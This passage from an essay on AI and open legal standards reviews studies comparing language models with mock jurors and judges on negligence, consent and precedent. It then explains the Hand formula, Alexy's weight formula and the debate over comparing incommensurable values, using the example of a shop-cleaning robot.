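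The models match people less well on the size of the effects. They gave custom about twice as much weight as people did, and cost about four times as much. Arbel suggests that the models may have learned to weigh cost partly from legal texts, or that people care a little about cost and Jaeger's experiment was too small to detect it. The second explanation can't account for the whole gap, because even allowing for the size of Jaeger's sample, the human effect could plausibly be only as high as 2.56 points, well below the models' 4.41.

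These errors would matter to a designer who copied the models, and correcting one would not correct the other. Relying too heavily on custom would make an AI even more likely than a jury to excuse a careless practice that everyone follows, while relying too heavily on cost would make it more likely to excuse a shop that skipped an expensive precaution.

The second experiment came from Roseanna Sommers's *Commonsense Consent* (2020). A customer buys a product mainly to earn reward points and plans to give the product to charity. In one version, the clerk lies about what the product is, passing off a camera as a bicycle. In the other, the clerk lies about the points. People said the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they thought the customer had consented more fully when the lie was about the points than when it was about the product. This contradicts the usual legal view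 that deception undermines consent when it concerns something the victim cares about.

The models reproduced the paradox. Overall, they rated the lie about the points as more important, yet they also rated consent higher in that version. Seven of the eight models individually gave higher consent ratings too. But the size of the ratings again differed from people's. On a seven-point scale, people's ratings of consent rose from 3.68 to 4.72 when the lie concerned the points, while the models' ratings rose only from 2.08 to 2.42. People were undecided about whether the customer had consented, while the models mostly answered that the customer had not. Arbel speculates that the companies' safety training makes the models cautious about finding consent.

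In the third experiment, by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, a salesperson and a flyer promise a consumer that there are no fees, but the small print authorises a $2.99 fee for every payment. All eight models thought that a court was likely to enforce the fee, that the consumer had consented to it only to some extent, and that it was unfair. The public and a comparison group from Harvard and Yale law schools also rated enforcement highest, consent next and fairness lowest, so this order doesn't show which group the models resemble. The ratings themselves were closer to the public's for five models and to the law school group's for three, a split that could easily be due to chance. Giving the models characters to play moved six of the eight closer to the public.

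Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters. A regulator could use them to choose which of two warnings to test on the public, but not to predict that the better one would raise understanding from 3.2 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale. This limits their use for open standards, which require deciding how much weight each interest should get. The clerk in the shop already knows that both the customer on the floor and the oil in the aisle matter, but has to decide how long to spend on one while the other waits.

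The models' success in identifying what matters also needs some discounting, because all three experiments had appeared in law journals by 2021 and the training data may have included accounts of them. Random assignment doesn't solve this, since a model that had learned Jaeger's result could still reproduce it in separate sessions. Arbel acknowledges that he can't completely rule this out. A new experiment, run on people and models at the same time, would be a stronger test.

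### Deciding cases as a judge

Other researchers have compared how models decide cases with how judges do, instead of with the views of the public, usually in terms of formalism and realism. Formalists decide by the legal materials alone, such as statutes and precedents. Realists decide partly by what seems just or sensible, even if the legal materials support a different result. The words also name theories about judges. In the academic sense, a legal realist thinks that judges in fact decide in the realist way, whatever they write in their opinions.

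Spamann and Klöhn tested this on 31 US federal judges in a 2016 experiment. The judges heard a simulated appeal by a military leader convicted of aiding war crimes. He had supported an army that attacked civilians, and the legal question was whether a conviction required that he had directed his help specifically at the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and others one that supported reversing it. The researchers also made the defendant either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

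The judges acted like legal realists. The defendant's character had a significant effect on their decisions, but the precedent did not. When the precedent supported the conviction, all the judges given the unrepentant defendant upheld it, compared with 40% of those given the repentant one. Each of these groups had only about eight judges, so the exact percentages are unreliable. In a later study, 91 law students acted like formalists, mostly following precedent and ignoring the defendant's character.

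In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the same case 25 times in each of the four versions. It upheld the repentant defendant's conviction every time the precedent supported doing so. Across all the versions, the precedent clearly affected its decisions, while the defendant's character had no effect. In these respects GPT-4o resembled the students.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o act more like a judge. They told it that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. Its opinions then mentioned the defendant's remorse but dismissed it as irrelevant. When they asked it to decide as a legal realist, it still upheld the conviction and explained why the precedent was good policy. The defendant's character affected the result only when they asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar.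 It then agreed more often with the conviction of the repentant man, which is the opposite of how the judges responded, though Posner and Saran count the result as a step towards the judges.

Newer models gave mixed results. Posner and Saran had shortened the trial judgment and the precedent for GPT-4o because the full texts were too long for it. In eight later tests, models read everything in full. Three of these tests showed the same kind of sympathy as the judges, one showed the reverse and four showed neither. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model tested, showed neither. Posner and Saran suggest that their summaries may have removed the cues to the defendant's character. That seems doubtful, because they say those cues appeared only in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o had received word for word.

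A more likely explanation is that models learn from what judges write. None of the judges in the experiment mentioned sympathy when explaining a decision, even though it appears to have influenced them. A model that learns from judicial opinions, textbooks and civics lessons therefore learns what Posner and Saran call the official story, in which judges simply apply the law, and training it on more opinions would not correct this.

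It is harder to settle whether this makes the models worse judges. Posner and Saran lean towards thinking it does, because the models decided like students and nobody believes that students would make better judges than professionals. But students could be worse at everything else a judge does and still be better at ignoring an irrelevant fact. If remorse after a war has no bearing on whether a man aided war crimes, the students and GPT-4o were right to ignore it. Realists reply that judges who soften the law when it produces bad results help keep it acceptable to the public. That reply is stronger for a rule that has produced an absurd result than for a war crimes conviction that might depend on whether the judge likes the defendant.

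### A standard with one right answer

The war crimes case tested obedience to precedent. A second study compares a rule with a standard directly, so it seems closer to the problem of open standards. Klerman and Spamann had given 61 US federal judges a case in which a woman was badly hurt in a car accident while her friend was driving. Her damages for pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life came to $750,000. Nebraska law let her recover all of it, while Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

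Some of them sat in Wyoming, whose rule is to apply the law of the place of the accident. The others sat in South Dakota, whose standard favours the law of whichever state has "the most significant relationship" with the dispute. The researchers counted a South Dakota decision as correct if it applied the law of the state where both friends lived at the time of the accident. They also varied the friends' home state, the location of the accident, and which friend was more sympathetic.

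By this measure, the judges followed the law 52% of the time, little better than chance. The figure was 77% under the rule and 46% under the standard, but only 13 judges were given the rule, and the difference was not statistically significant. Sympathy made no clear difference this time. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave the case to GPT-5, which chose the correct law in all 200 runs. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while older models ranged from 50% to 92%.

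This result is much weaker evidence about open standards than it seems. To mark answers as right or wrong, the experiment needed a standard with one right answer. The materials supplied one by including two South Dakota cases in which the court had applied the law of the state where both parties lived. Once a court has settled what a standard requires in cases of this kind, following it is much like following a rule. GPT-5 showed that it could find the settled answer in a large pile of documents, but it did not have to weigh anything that the law had left open.

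Alternatively, the standard may really have been open, in which case some of the judges' errors were not errors. Posner and Saran raise this doubt themselves. The official commentary says only that the state where both parties live is "likely" to have the closest relationship to the case, and it lists other connections that a court should consider. One judge chose Kansas because the friends had rented the car there, the accident happened there and the victim was treated there. A standard permits this kind of weighing. If the judge was entitled to reach that conclusion, GPT-5's perfect score measures its agreement with the experiment's designers rather than its accuracy.

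The comparison between the rule and the standard is also flawed because the two differ in content as well as form. The rule always favored the law of the place of the accident, and the standard always favored the law of the shared home. If judges followed the law more often in Wyoming, it might be because rules constrain them more, or because they find it natural to apply the law of the place where an accident happened. Similarly, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, followed the standard 100% of the time and the rule 0% of the time, probably because it chose the law of the shared home in both cases rather than because it obeys only standards.

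Another possible explanation is that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two-thirds of her damages, and a vague standard gave them more room to act on that view than a rule did. They chose Nebraska, which had no cap on damages, 69% of the time, although it was the correct answer in only 54% of their cases. But some were mistaken. Of the 17 South Dakota judges who wrongly chose Nebraska, nine relied on where the parties lived after the accident, even though only their homes at the time of the accident counted.

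GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions, and in seven of the 21 it cited Nebraska's lack of a cap as a reason. So the older model sometimes considered whether the result was fair, and its explanations were more open about this than the judges' were. GPT-5 gave the expected answer every time. Posner and Saran conclude that models are becoming more formalist as they improve. That may be true of cases with a settled answer, but two studies of precedent and choice of law are weak evidence for how a model would decide whether a four-minute delay was reasonable.

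### Unstable answers and uniform answers

A model can stand in for human judgment only if its answers don't depend on accidents of wording or chance. Earlier research found that they often did. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) drew 500 hard questions from real cases, each with the facts, both parties' arguments and the question of who should win. They put each question to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 several times in the same words. Each model sometimes changed its choice of winner, even at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. According to Posner and Saran, some models did so on up to half of the questions.

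*Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested whether models agree with people about the ordinary meaning of legal language, such as whether a particular thing falls under a particular word. Some models gave almost the same answer whatever the scenario. Agreement with people was moderate at best, and strongest in larger models trained to follow instructions. Posner and Saran review two other studies, by Choi and by Waldon and colleagues, which found that small changes in wording could considerably change a model's answer to a legal question.

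Most of the models in this research are now obsolete, and at least part of the problem no longer appears in newer ones. In the car accident case, GPT-5 gave the same verdict in all 25 runs of each version. Posner and Saran then reworded the instructions, telling the model that it was in an experiment and that the researchers had deliberately chosen the details, and its score stayed at 100%. This is good evidence that newer models are consistent when the materials point to one answer, but not that they are consistent on questions like those of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, which were hard because each side had a respectable argument.

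There is some evidence that the wording of a prompt still affects how models answer such questions. In the negligence experiment, Arbel found that giving the models characters to play cut the effect of cost from 6.75 points to 4.41 and raised the effect of custom from 8.50 to 9.71. Whether GPT-5 Chat reproduced the paradox about consent also depended on whether the prompt gave it a character. A designer who wants a model to match the public's judgments would therefore have to test prompts against real people's answers, and the best prompt for negligence may not be the best for contracts. Gemini 3 Pro is the newest model in any of these studies, and later models may behave differently.

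Perfectly steady answers would bring a problem of their own if they hid disagreement among people. The 48 judges who applied South Dakota's standard split almost evenly, with 22 giving the expected answer and 26 the other one. A lawyer advising the injured woman needs to know about that split, because it tells her that the case could go either way. GPT-5's verdicts would suggest that it couldn't. Similarly, a landlord who asks one of Patel and colleagues' models about notice will hear "24 hours" and may never learn that tenants disagree about it. (If everybody consults the same few models, public argument about the standard may suffer as well.)

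Asking the model how people would divide is an obvious remedy, but it worked poorly in the war crimes case. Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, and it predicted 18 (72%) in three versions of the case and 17 (68%) in the fourth. The share of real judges who upheld it ranged from 40% to 100% across the versions, so GPT-4o missed nearly everything that influenced their decisions. A newer model might do better, but until someone shows that it does, a model's estimate of how opinion divides deserves no more trust than its single answers.

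### What agreement with people can establish

Even if a future model matched the public on every one of these tests, its usefulness would depend on the legal standard. Arbel distinguishes standards based on what people actually think from those based on what they ought to do. Whether an advertisement misleads a reasonable consumer depends largely on how consumers react to it, so a model that predicts their reactions well comes close to answering the question. A regulator would still want to check the model against a real survey occasionally, since people's understanding of a phrase such as "made in the USA" can change after the model's training ends.

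Negligence involves both kinds of question. What people expect of a shop is relevant to whether it took due care, but a court may decide that people expect too little. Arbel argues that judges would have to justify departing from public opinion if there were a record of it, and this still applies to such cases. The argument is less useful for a cleaning robot, which has to act on one view or the other before anyone has explained why public opinion should or shouldn't prevail.

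The human answers are also an imperfect substitute for the judgments that count in law. Patel and colleagues' participants answered in seconds and, like Jaeger's mock jurors, never deliberated. A model that matched their answers exactly would reproduce people's first reactions. To test whether a model can predict a jury, researchers would have to compare its answers with the decisions of juries that deliberated on the same evidence.

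## Can care and proportionality be calculated?

Designers could have the cleaning robot work out the risks of a four-minute delay and the burden of avoiding it, instead of predicting what people would say about the delay. This is commensuration, and lawyers have two well-known formulas for it. The Hand formula, from American negligence law, compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The weight formula, from German constitutional theory, applies to the balancing stage of the proportionality test, where the interests often have no price.

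### The Hand formula

Learned Hand, the judge who wrote *The T.J. Hooper*, set out his formula in another case about barges, the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, two men from a tug readjusted the lines holding a row of barges to a Manhattan pier. The row broke loose, and one barge, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near her bottom. She sank with her cargo of flour. Her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he would have noticed the leak, and two nearby tugs could have kept her afloat with their pumps. The court had to decide whether her owner had been careless in leaving her unattended.

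Hand reviewed the earlier cases and found no general rule about absent bargees. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the severity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P × L. Economists call P × L the expected loss, meaning the average loss over many similar occasions.

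Suppose a non-slip mat in the cooking-oil aisle costs a shop $40 a year and would prevent a fall that causes $100,000 of harm. If the odds of such a fall are 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is $100, and leaving out the mat is negligent. If the odds are 1 in 5,000, the expected loss is $20, and the shop may do without the mat. The expected loss equals the cost of the mat when the odds are 1 in 2,500.

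Hand put no numbers on the variables. He held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

### Extra care and other people's care

Many precautions come in degrees, so economists use a marginal version of the formula, which compares the cost of each further step with the harm that step prevents. Suppose spills cause an expected loss of $50 a day in a shop that never checks its aisles, and each check costs $10 of staff time.

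| Checks a day | Expected loss | Saved by the last check | Cost of the last check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | – | – |
| 1 | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| 2 | $12 | $8 | $10 |

Only the first check is worth its cost. A robot that evaluated the two checks together would wrongly run both, because they cost $20 and save $38 in total.

How much a precaution saves also depends on what other people do. *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* (Feldman and Kim, 2005) gives figures that can be applied to two neighbouring shops. One has an old freezer with a 10% chance of leaking and ruining $1,000 of the other's stock, an expected loss of $100. The freezer's owner can remove the risk with a $60 repair, or the neighbour can halve it by spending $40 on pallets. If neither does anything, both are negligent, since $60 is less than $100 and $40 is less than the $50 the pallets would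 save. But if the neighbour has bought the pallets, the $60 repair would save only $50, so the freezer's owner may skip it.

This result is poor because the repair alone costs $60, while the pallets and the remaining risk cost $90. The usual economic model avoids it by judging each party as if the other had taken the efficient amount of care, which makes the freezer's owner negligent whatever the neighbour does. Feldman and Kim think that Hand instead judged the barge's owner in light of what the tug's crew actually did, and they show that this approach can leave both sides in an inefficient arrangement. Anyone programming a robot with the formula would have to choose between the two versions. Hand's version could let the robot take less care around customers who watch their step.

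### The price of an injury

The formula also needs a price for the injury, which can matter as much as the odds. The expected yearly loss from a fall in the oil aisle might be any of these:

| Price of the injury | Odds of 1 in 1,000 | Odds of 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $30 | $6 |
| $100,000 | $100 | $20 |
| $300,000 | $300 | $60 |

The $40 mat is worth buying in three of the six cases. The shop may leave it out at the lowest price and needs it at the highest, whichever of the two odds it uses.

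Governments publish dollar values for preventing a death. The U.S. Department of Transportation values a statistical life, meaning the prevention of one expected death, at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. These values are partly policy choices. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in 2024 to value the lives of people under 18 at twice the adult figure, or up to about $26 million, and dropped the policy in February 2026. For the same hazard, a design change that costs $20 million for each child it saves would have passed a cost-benefit test under the old policy but would fail now.

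A calculation can also leave out a harm. Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the US Environmental Protection Agency will no longer put a monetary value on health benefits when it sets limits on air pollution. If the calculation still includes the costs to industry, leaving out the health benefits has the same effect as valuing them at zero.

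Some injuries are especially hard to price. In the Seventh Circuit's *McCarty v. Pheasant Run, Inc* (1987), a man pried open the sliding glass door of a hotel room and attacked the guest, Dula McCarty. She argued that the hotel should have fitted a better lock or had more than two guards on duty for its more than 500 rooms. The jury sided with the hotel, and Judge Richard Posner, a leading advocate of the Hand formula (not the Posner who tested GPT-4o), upheld the verdict. In an alternative dissent published in *McCarty v. Pheasant Run, Inc* (2020), Hannah Brenner Johnson objects to using the formula in cases of sexual violence because the loss of personal autonomy is often undervalued and misunderstood.

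The answer also depends on whose costs count. Suppose that leaving the oil aisle open for an hour has an expected loss of $100, and that closing it would cost the shop $40 in sales and send 100 customers on a detour that each would pay $1 to avoid. The shop must close the aisle if only its own costs count, but not if the customers' $100 of inconvenience counts too. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and he considered the bargee's freedom as well as the owner's expense when assessing the burden.

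### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy designed a formula that does not need prices. In *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), he starts from a principle he finds in constitutional law: the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. He then grades three things on each side.

- *Intensity of interference (I).* For the right, this is how badly the measure restricts it. For the competing aim, it is how badly the aim would suffer without the measure. A light interference scores 1, a moderate one 2 and a serious one 4.
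- *Abstract weight (W).* This is how important the right or aim is apart from the particular case. Life, for example, has more abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes. The same scale applies, and equal weights cancel out.
- *Reliability (R).* This is how certain it is that the measure would have the supposed effects. Reliable premises score 1, plausible ones 1/2, and those that are merely not evidently false 1/4.

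The formula multiplies the three grades for the right and divides the result by the product of the three grades for the aim:

(I × W × R for the right) ÷ (I × W × R for the aim)

If the answer is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the measure is justified.

Alexy's first example is the duty to print health warnings on tobacco products. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered this a minor restriction on the producers' freedom to pursue their profession, so it scores 1. The health risks of smoking are a serious reason for the warnings, so they score 4. With equal abstract weights and reliable evidence on both sides, the result is 1 ÷ 4, and the warnings are clearly justified. The court called the outcome obvious. A total ban on tobacco would be a serious interference, so the result would be 4 ÷ 4, a tie.

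Doubtful evidence can reverse a result. Suppose a city installs cameras in its covered market to catch spills early. The cameras certainly interfere with shoppers' privacy to a moderate degree (2), and preventing broken hips is a serious reason for installing them (4). The result then depends on how good the evidence is that cameras prevent falls.

| Evidence that cameras prevent falls | Calculation | Result |
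|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 2 ÷ (4 × 1) = 0.5 | Cameras justified |
| Plausible | 2 ÷ (4 × 1/2) = 1 | Tie |
| Not evidently false | 2 ÷ (4 × 1/4) = 2 | Cameras disproportionate |

Alexy holds that a tie gives the legislature discretion. Balancing has not determined an answer, so the constitutional court should leave the legislature's choice alone. Ties will be common, because three of the nine possible pairs of intensity grades are equal. But this discretion belongs to lawmakers, and a robot that calculates a tie still has to decide what to do about the oil.

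### Where an AI would get the numbers

To use the Hand formula, an AI needs a list of possible precautions, the cost of each, the odds of harm with and without it, and a price for the harm. Costs are usually the easiest to find. Prices can come from government figures or past damages awards, each of which reflects its own policy choices. The odds are often the hardest to find, because serious accidents are rare. If each shop in a chain of 1,000 had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall each year, the chain would expect one fall a year. At 1 in 5,000, it would expect one every five years. But even at the higher odds, the chain has a 37% chance of getting through a year without a fall, so one such year is weak evidence of whether the mats are worth buying.

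AI systems may still have better figures than people. In a 1949 opinion, *Moisan v. Loftus*, Hand complained that statistics on the probability of an accident are never available. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an AI's internal risk assessments could supply the probabilities and losses the formula needs, and that an injured person could demand them as evidence. This is plausible for a robot that records every spill and near miss. The recorded estimates could be wrong, though, and a court would need to compare them with what happened.

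The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed a test that needs less information, because it doesn't require a price for an injury or a cost for a precaution. As quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an AI is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all actors, human and AI, doing the same task. Suppose the weights are shares of the work, and that people clean up 70% of spills with 10 falls per 100,000, while robots clean up the rest with 4. The average is 8.2, so a robot with 6 falls per 100,000 passes. Once robots do 90% of the work, the average drops to 4.6 and the same robot fails. But the test assesses a whole record of performance, so the robot can't use it to decide whether to leave aisle two for aisle five.

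Alexy's formula needs grades rather than measurements, and past decisions are one source of them. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) distinguishes case-by-case balancing from definitional balancing, in which a constitutional court settles how two rights relate and so guides later decisions. An AI could take its grades from settled cases like the tobacco one, but unsettled cases would still need new grades.

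Language models do not yet seem good at supplying them. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner* (2026) compared models' analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights with the court's own judgments. The models' proportionality analysis was shallow and missed the court's practical balancing, and they were biased towards finding a violation. In *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026), leading models scored about 50–57% on structured human rights reasoning, and their results varied widely between runs. Neither study tested whether models can grade interferences on Alexy's scale, so the evidence is indirect. Still, if a model graded the cameras as a moderate interference on one run and a serious one on the next, the formula would give different verdicts. It would be safer to have people set the grades for common situations in advance.

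### What rough numbers are good for

A formula always produces the same answer from the same inputs, so two robots with the same figures will treat the same spill alike. Harris County magistrates, by contrast, often treated similar defendants differently. The drawback of a formula's consistency is that a wrong figure will produce the same mistake in every shop that uses it.

A formula also makes assumptions visible. A regulator who thinks $30,000 is too little for a broken hip can object to that figure more easily than to a robot's general attitude to risk. Alexy shows that the weight formula can also reveal a court's unstated assumptions. In its cannabis decision, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld a criminal ban although it described the lawmakers' evidence as only "maintainable", which scores 1/2. If the ban had been a serious interference with liberty, the result would have been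 at least 4 ÷ (4 × 1/2), or 2, and the ban would have been unconstitutional. The court must therefore have considered the interference moderate at most. Someone who thinks that punishing people for using cannabis is a serious interference can dispute that premise directly.

Sensitivity tests, which repeat the calculation with different inputs, show which disagreements affect the decision. Suppose the shop could put up a warning sign for $5 a year that works as well as the mat. The expected loss is above $5 at every combination of price and odds in the earlier table, so the shop should put up the sign even if nobody can agree on what a broken hip is worth. If the mat is the only option, the answer depends on the price and the odds, and better estimates are worth getting.

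### Are the numbers only judgments in disguise?

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that there are no rational standards for weighing one right against another, so judges do it arbitrarily or out of habit. Bernhard Schlink, a German constitutional lawyer, likewise thought that balancing is ultimately subjective. If they are correct, giving an interference with a right a numerical grade, such as 2, makes a personal opinion look like a measurement.

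Alexy accepts part of this criticism. He says that the real premises of his formula are judgments, not numbers, and that constitutional values can't be measured on a continuous scale. Even three grades are sometimes hard to apply. But he replies that ordinary legal deduction depends on judgments too. Before a court can sentence someone for murder under German law, it may have to decide whether killing a sleeping person counts as treacherous, and logic alone cannot settle that. In both kinds of reasoning, the judgments are rational if people can give reasons for them and criticise those reasons. (Whether such different values can be compared at all is a separate philosophical question.)

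His best example concerns the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression because it might discourage the magazine from publishing similar work. It considered "born Murderer" a moderate or even light injury to the officer, because the magazine had jokingly described many people this way, including the federal president, whom it called a "born Citizen". The result is 2 or 4, and either way the officer should get no damages for that phrase. "Cripple" was a serious injury because it was humiliating, which makes a tie, and the court let the damages for it stand. The court gave reasons for these grades, which answers the charge that they were arbitrary, though readers can still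 dispute them.

Alexy's reply defends the numbers themselves less well. When the evidence is reliable and the abstract weights are equal, the choice of numbers makes no difference, because any rising scale gives the same winner. But the choice can change the result when the evidence is in doubt. If a serious reason scored 3 instead of 4, the cameras with merely plausible evidence would go from a tie to 2 ÷ (3 × 1/2), or about 1.3, and become disproportionate on the same facts. Alexy prefers a scale that doubles because he thinks a right counts more and more heavily against an interference as the interference becomes more severe. This supports a steep scale, but not exactly 1, 2 and 4. Software that uses the formula should therefore try several scales and treat a case as undecided if the answer changes.

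### Do courts reason this way?

Wright (2003) reports in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"* that courts seldom use the Hand formula. Hand referred to the test in only eleven opinions during five decades as a federal judge. From 1947 to July 2002, federal appeals courts cited *Carroll Towing* 57 times, and 25 of those citations came from Richard Posner's court after he joined it. Standard jury instructions almost never include the formula. Benjamin Zipursky also denies, in *Sleight of Hand*, that the formula captures what negligence means. Hand himself called attempts to quantify negligence "illusory" in *Moisan* and thought that they helped, if at all, by directing attention to the factor that decides a case.

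Posner answered in *McCarty* that courts use the formula without naming it. Illinois courts, whose law governed the case, don't define reasonable care, but he argued that they consider the same factors and relate them in the same way. He conceded that the formula has "greater analytic than operational significance", because the parties rarely give juries the necessary figures, so juries have to estimate the factors by intuition.

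Wright's citation counts can't refute this, since a court may use a test without citing it. His reading of the cases is stronger evidence. In *Carroll Towing* itself, any genuine excuse for the bargee's absence would apparently have cleared the owner, however great the danger. Two years later, in a very similar case about an unattended railroad float that had broken loose, the same court did not mention the formula. It found no negligence, partly because owners didn't usually keep anyone aboard.

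An AI that predicts verdicts should therefore not rely on the formula, especially as mock jurors seem to give little attention to whether a precaution is worth its cost. A robot choosing its own precautions has more reason to use it, since it must decide how much care to take before any jury meets. But its calculations could be used against the shop. Wright notes that courts often award punitive damages against people thought to have put others at substantial risk for their own gain. A record showing that the robot put a price on a customer's broken hip and left out the mat to save $40 might look like that kind of conduct.

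Wright's deeper objection is that the formula ignores who bears the risk and who benefits. In *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940), a driver injured his passenger by cutting a blind corner. Hand thought this was not gross negligence, partly because the risk was small and cutting the corner saved the driver some trouble. The Supreme Court reversed the decision. Wright argues that it is unjust to expose others, merely for one's own benefit, to substantial risks they haven't accepted, even if the benefit exceeds the expected harm.

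Designers could partly meet this objection by giving extra weight to injuries to other people. Wright cites research by Stephen Gilles finding that British courts ask whether a precaution's cost is disproportionate to the risk, not simply whether it is greater. If customers' injuries count triple, the expected loss at odds of 1 in 5,000 rises from $20 to $60, and the shop has to buy the $40 mat. But Wright also says that when courts consider a purely private benefit at all, they usually count it against the defendant. With the extra weight, the shop's saving would matter less, but it would still count in the shop's favour.

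## Can values with no common measure still be compared?

In 1974, Midwesco Enterprises agreed to install a boiler system at a Bendix factory in Ohio. Bendix later sued over the work. Ohio gave plaintiffs four years to sue for breach of contract, but did not count time when the defendant was not "present" in the state. An out-of-state company could be present only by appointing an agent to receive legal papers, which meant accepting the general authority of Ohio's courts. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down in *Bendix Autolite Corp. v. Midwesco Enterprises* (1988). Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, weighed the burden on interstate commerce against Ohio's interest in the law.

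Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but not with the weighing. He thought the two interests had no common measure, so comparing them was like asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. He would have struck down the law simply because it discriminated against companies from other states, and he would have left the weighing of costs and benefits to Congress.

Two interests may have no common unit, but it doesn't follow that nobody can rank them. Scalia's remark combines these two claims. If he was right, an AI that weighs privacy against preventing broken hips is producing nonsense, however good its data are.

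### Measuring and ranking

The Pythagoreans discovered that the side and the diagonal of a square have no common unit. However small a length you choose, it will not fit a whole number of times into both. Yet the diagonal is obviously longer. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, traces the word "incommensurable" to this discovery and recommends keeping it for values that lack a common unit. She calls things incomparable if no ranking of them is possible at all. (Many philosophers, including Joseph Raz, use the two words interchangeably, which causes much of the confusion.)

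People can compare things without a common unit in two ways. They can put them in order, as in a list of priorities, without saying how far apart the items are, or they can give a rough range for the difference. For example, a shop that leaves oil at its entrance all afternoon to spare a clerk ten seconds of mopping has acted badly, and people can see this without an exchange rate between the clerk's time and a customer's broken hip.

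A comparison does have to be made in some respect, which philosophers call a covering consideration or covering value. Scalia's question sounds absurd because it lacks one. A rock is better than a line drawn in the sand for holding down a tarpaulin. A court that weighs commerce against a state's interests therefore has to say in what respect it is comparing them, such as how well each outcome serves the constitution's purposes. That doesn't fully answer Scalia, because the court still has to know how much each interest contributes to those purposes.

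### The small-improvement argument

Suppose the city with the covered market can prevent falls in two ways. Cameras over every aisle would prevent about eight broken hips a year, but would record every shopper's face, and the city would keep the recordings for 30 days. Floor patrols would prevent about four broken hips a year and record nobody. The council studies both plans and can't say that either is better. Philosophers have an argument, which Chang named the small-improvement argument, against concluding that the plans are therefore equally good.

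1. The cameras are neither better nor worse than the patrols.
2. Cameras with recordings kept for 29 days are slightly better than cameras with recordings kept for 30.
3. The 29-day cameras are still not better than the patrols.
4. Therefore the 30-day cameras and the patrols are not equally good. If they were, anything better than one would be better than the other.

A small improvement to one option is enough to break a real tie. If the council were choosing between two identical cameras, a one-dollar discount on one would decide the choice. Raz made the argument famous in 1986 with the example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. A slightly higher salary at the law firm doesn't make law the better choice, so the two careers were not equal before the raise.

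The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The first and third premises are weak. A council that can't tell which plan is better may not be justified in concluding that neither is better.

### Incomparable, on a par, vague or unknown?

Raz accepts the argument and concludes that the options are incomparable. The chooser still has good reasons for each option, and reason permits either. Raz also thinks that some goods depend on people's refusal to compare them. Most people would be indignant if somebody offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. In Raz's view, people are capable of companionship partly because they regard it as something that money can't measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports Chang's objection that this makes incomparability depend on social conventions. The objection is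 weaker in law, which consists partly of conventions. The founders of a legal system can decide, for example, that it should not put a price on dignity.

Chang thinks the argument wrongly assumes that two things can be compared only if one is better or they are equal. She proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither was more creative than the other, but their work was too different for them to be exactly equal. To show that such things are still comparable, she imagines making one of them worse in small steps until it is clearly worse than the other. In the market case, the cameras' recordings would be kept for 31 days instead of 30, then 32, and so on up to fifty years. The fifty-year plan is clearly worse than the patrols, so those two are comparable. Chang holds that a small change in one respect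 can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so the plan must remain comparable with the patrols at every step back to 30 days.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument for parity looks like the sorites paradox about the bald tyre. If "comparable" is a vague word, the small steps prove nothing. If it is precise, someone who believes in incomparability can deny that every step preserves comparability. The objection is strong, but parity might exist even if the argument fails.

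John Broome thinks vagueness explains the whole puzzle. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), he compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. The colours at the red end are definitely redder than the orange and those at the purple end are definitely not, but in the middle there is no clear answer. "Better" may work like "redder". If so, the first premise of the small-improvement argument is not true, because it is indeterminate whether the cameras are better than the patrols.

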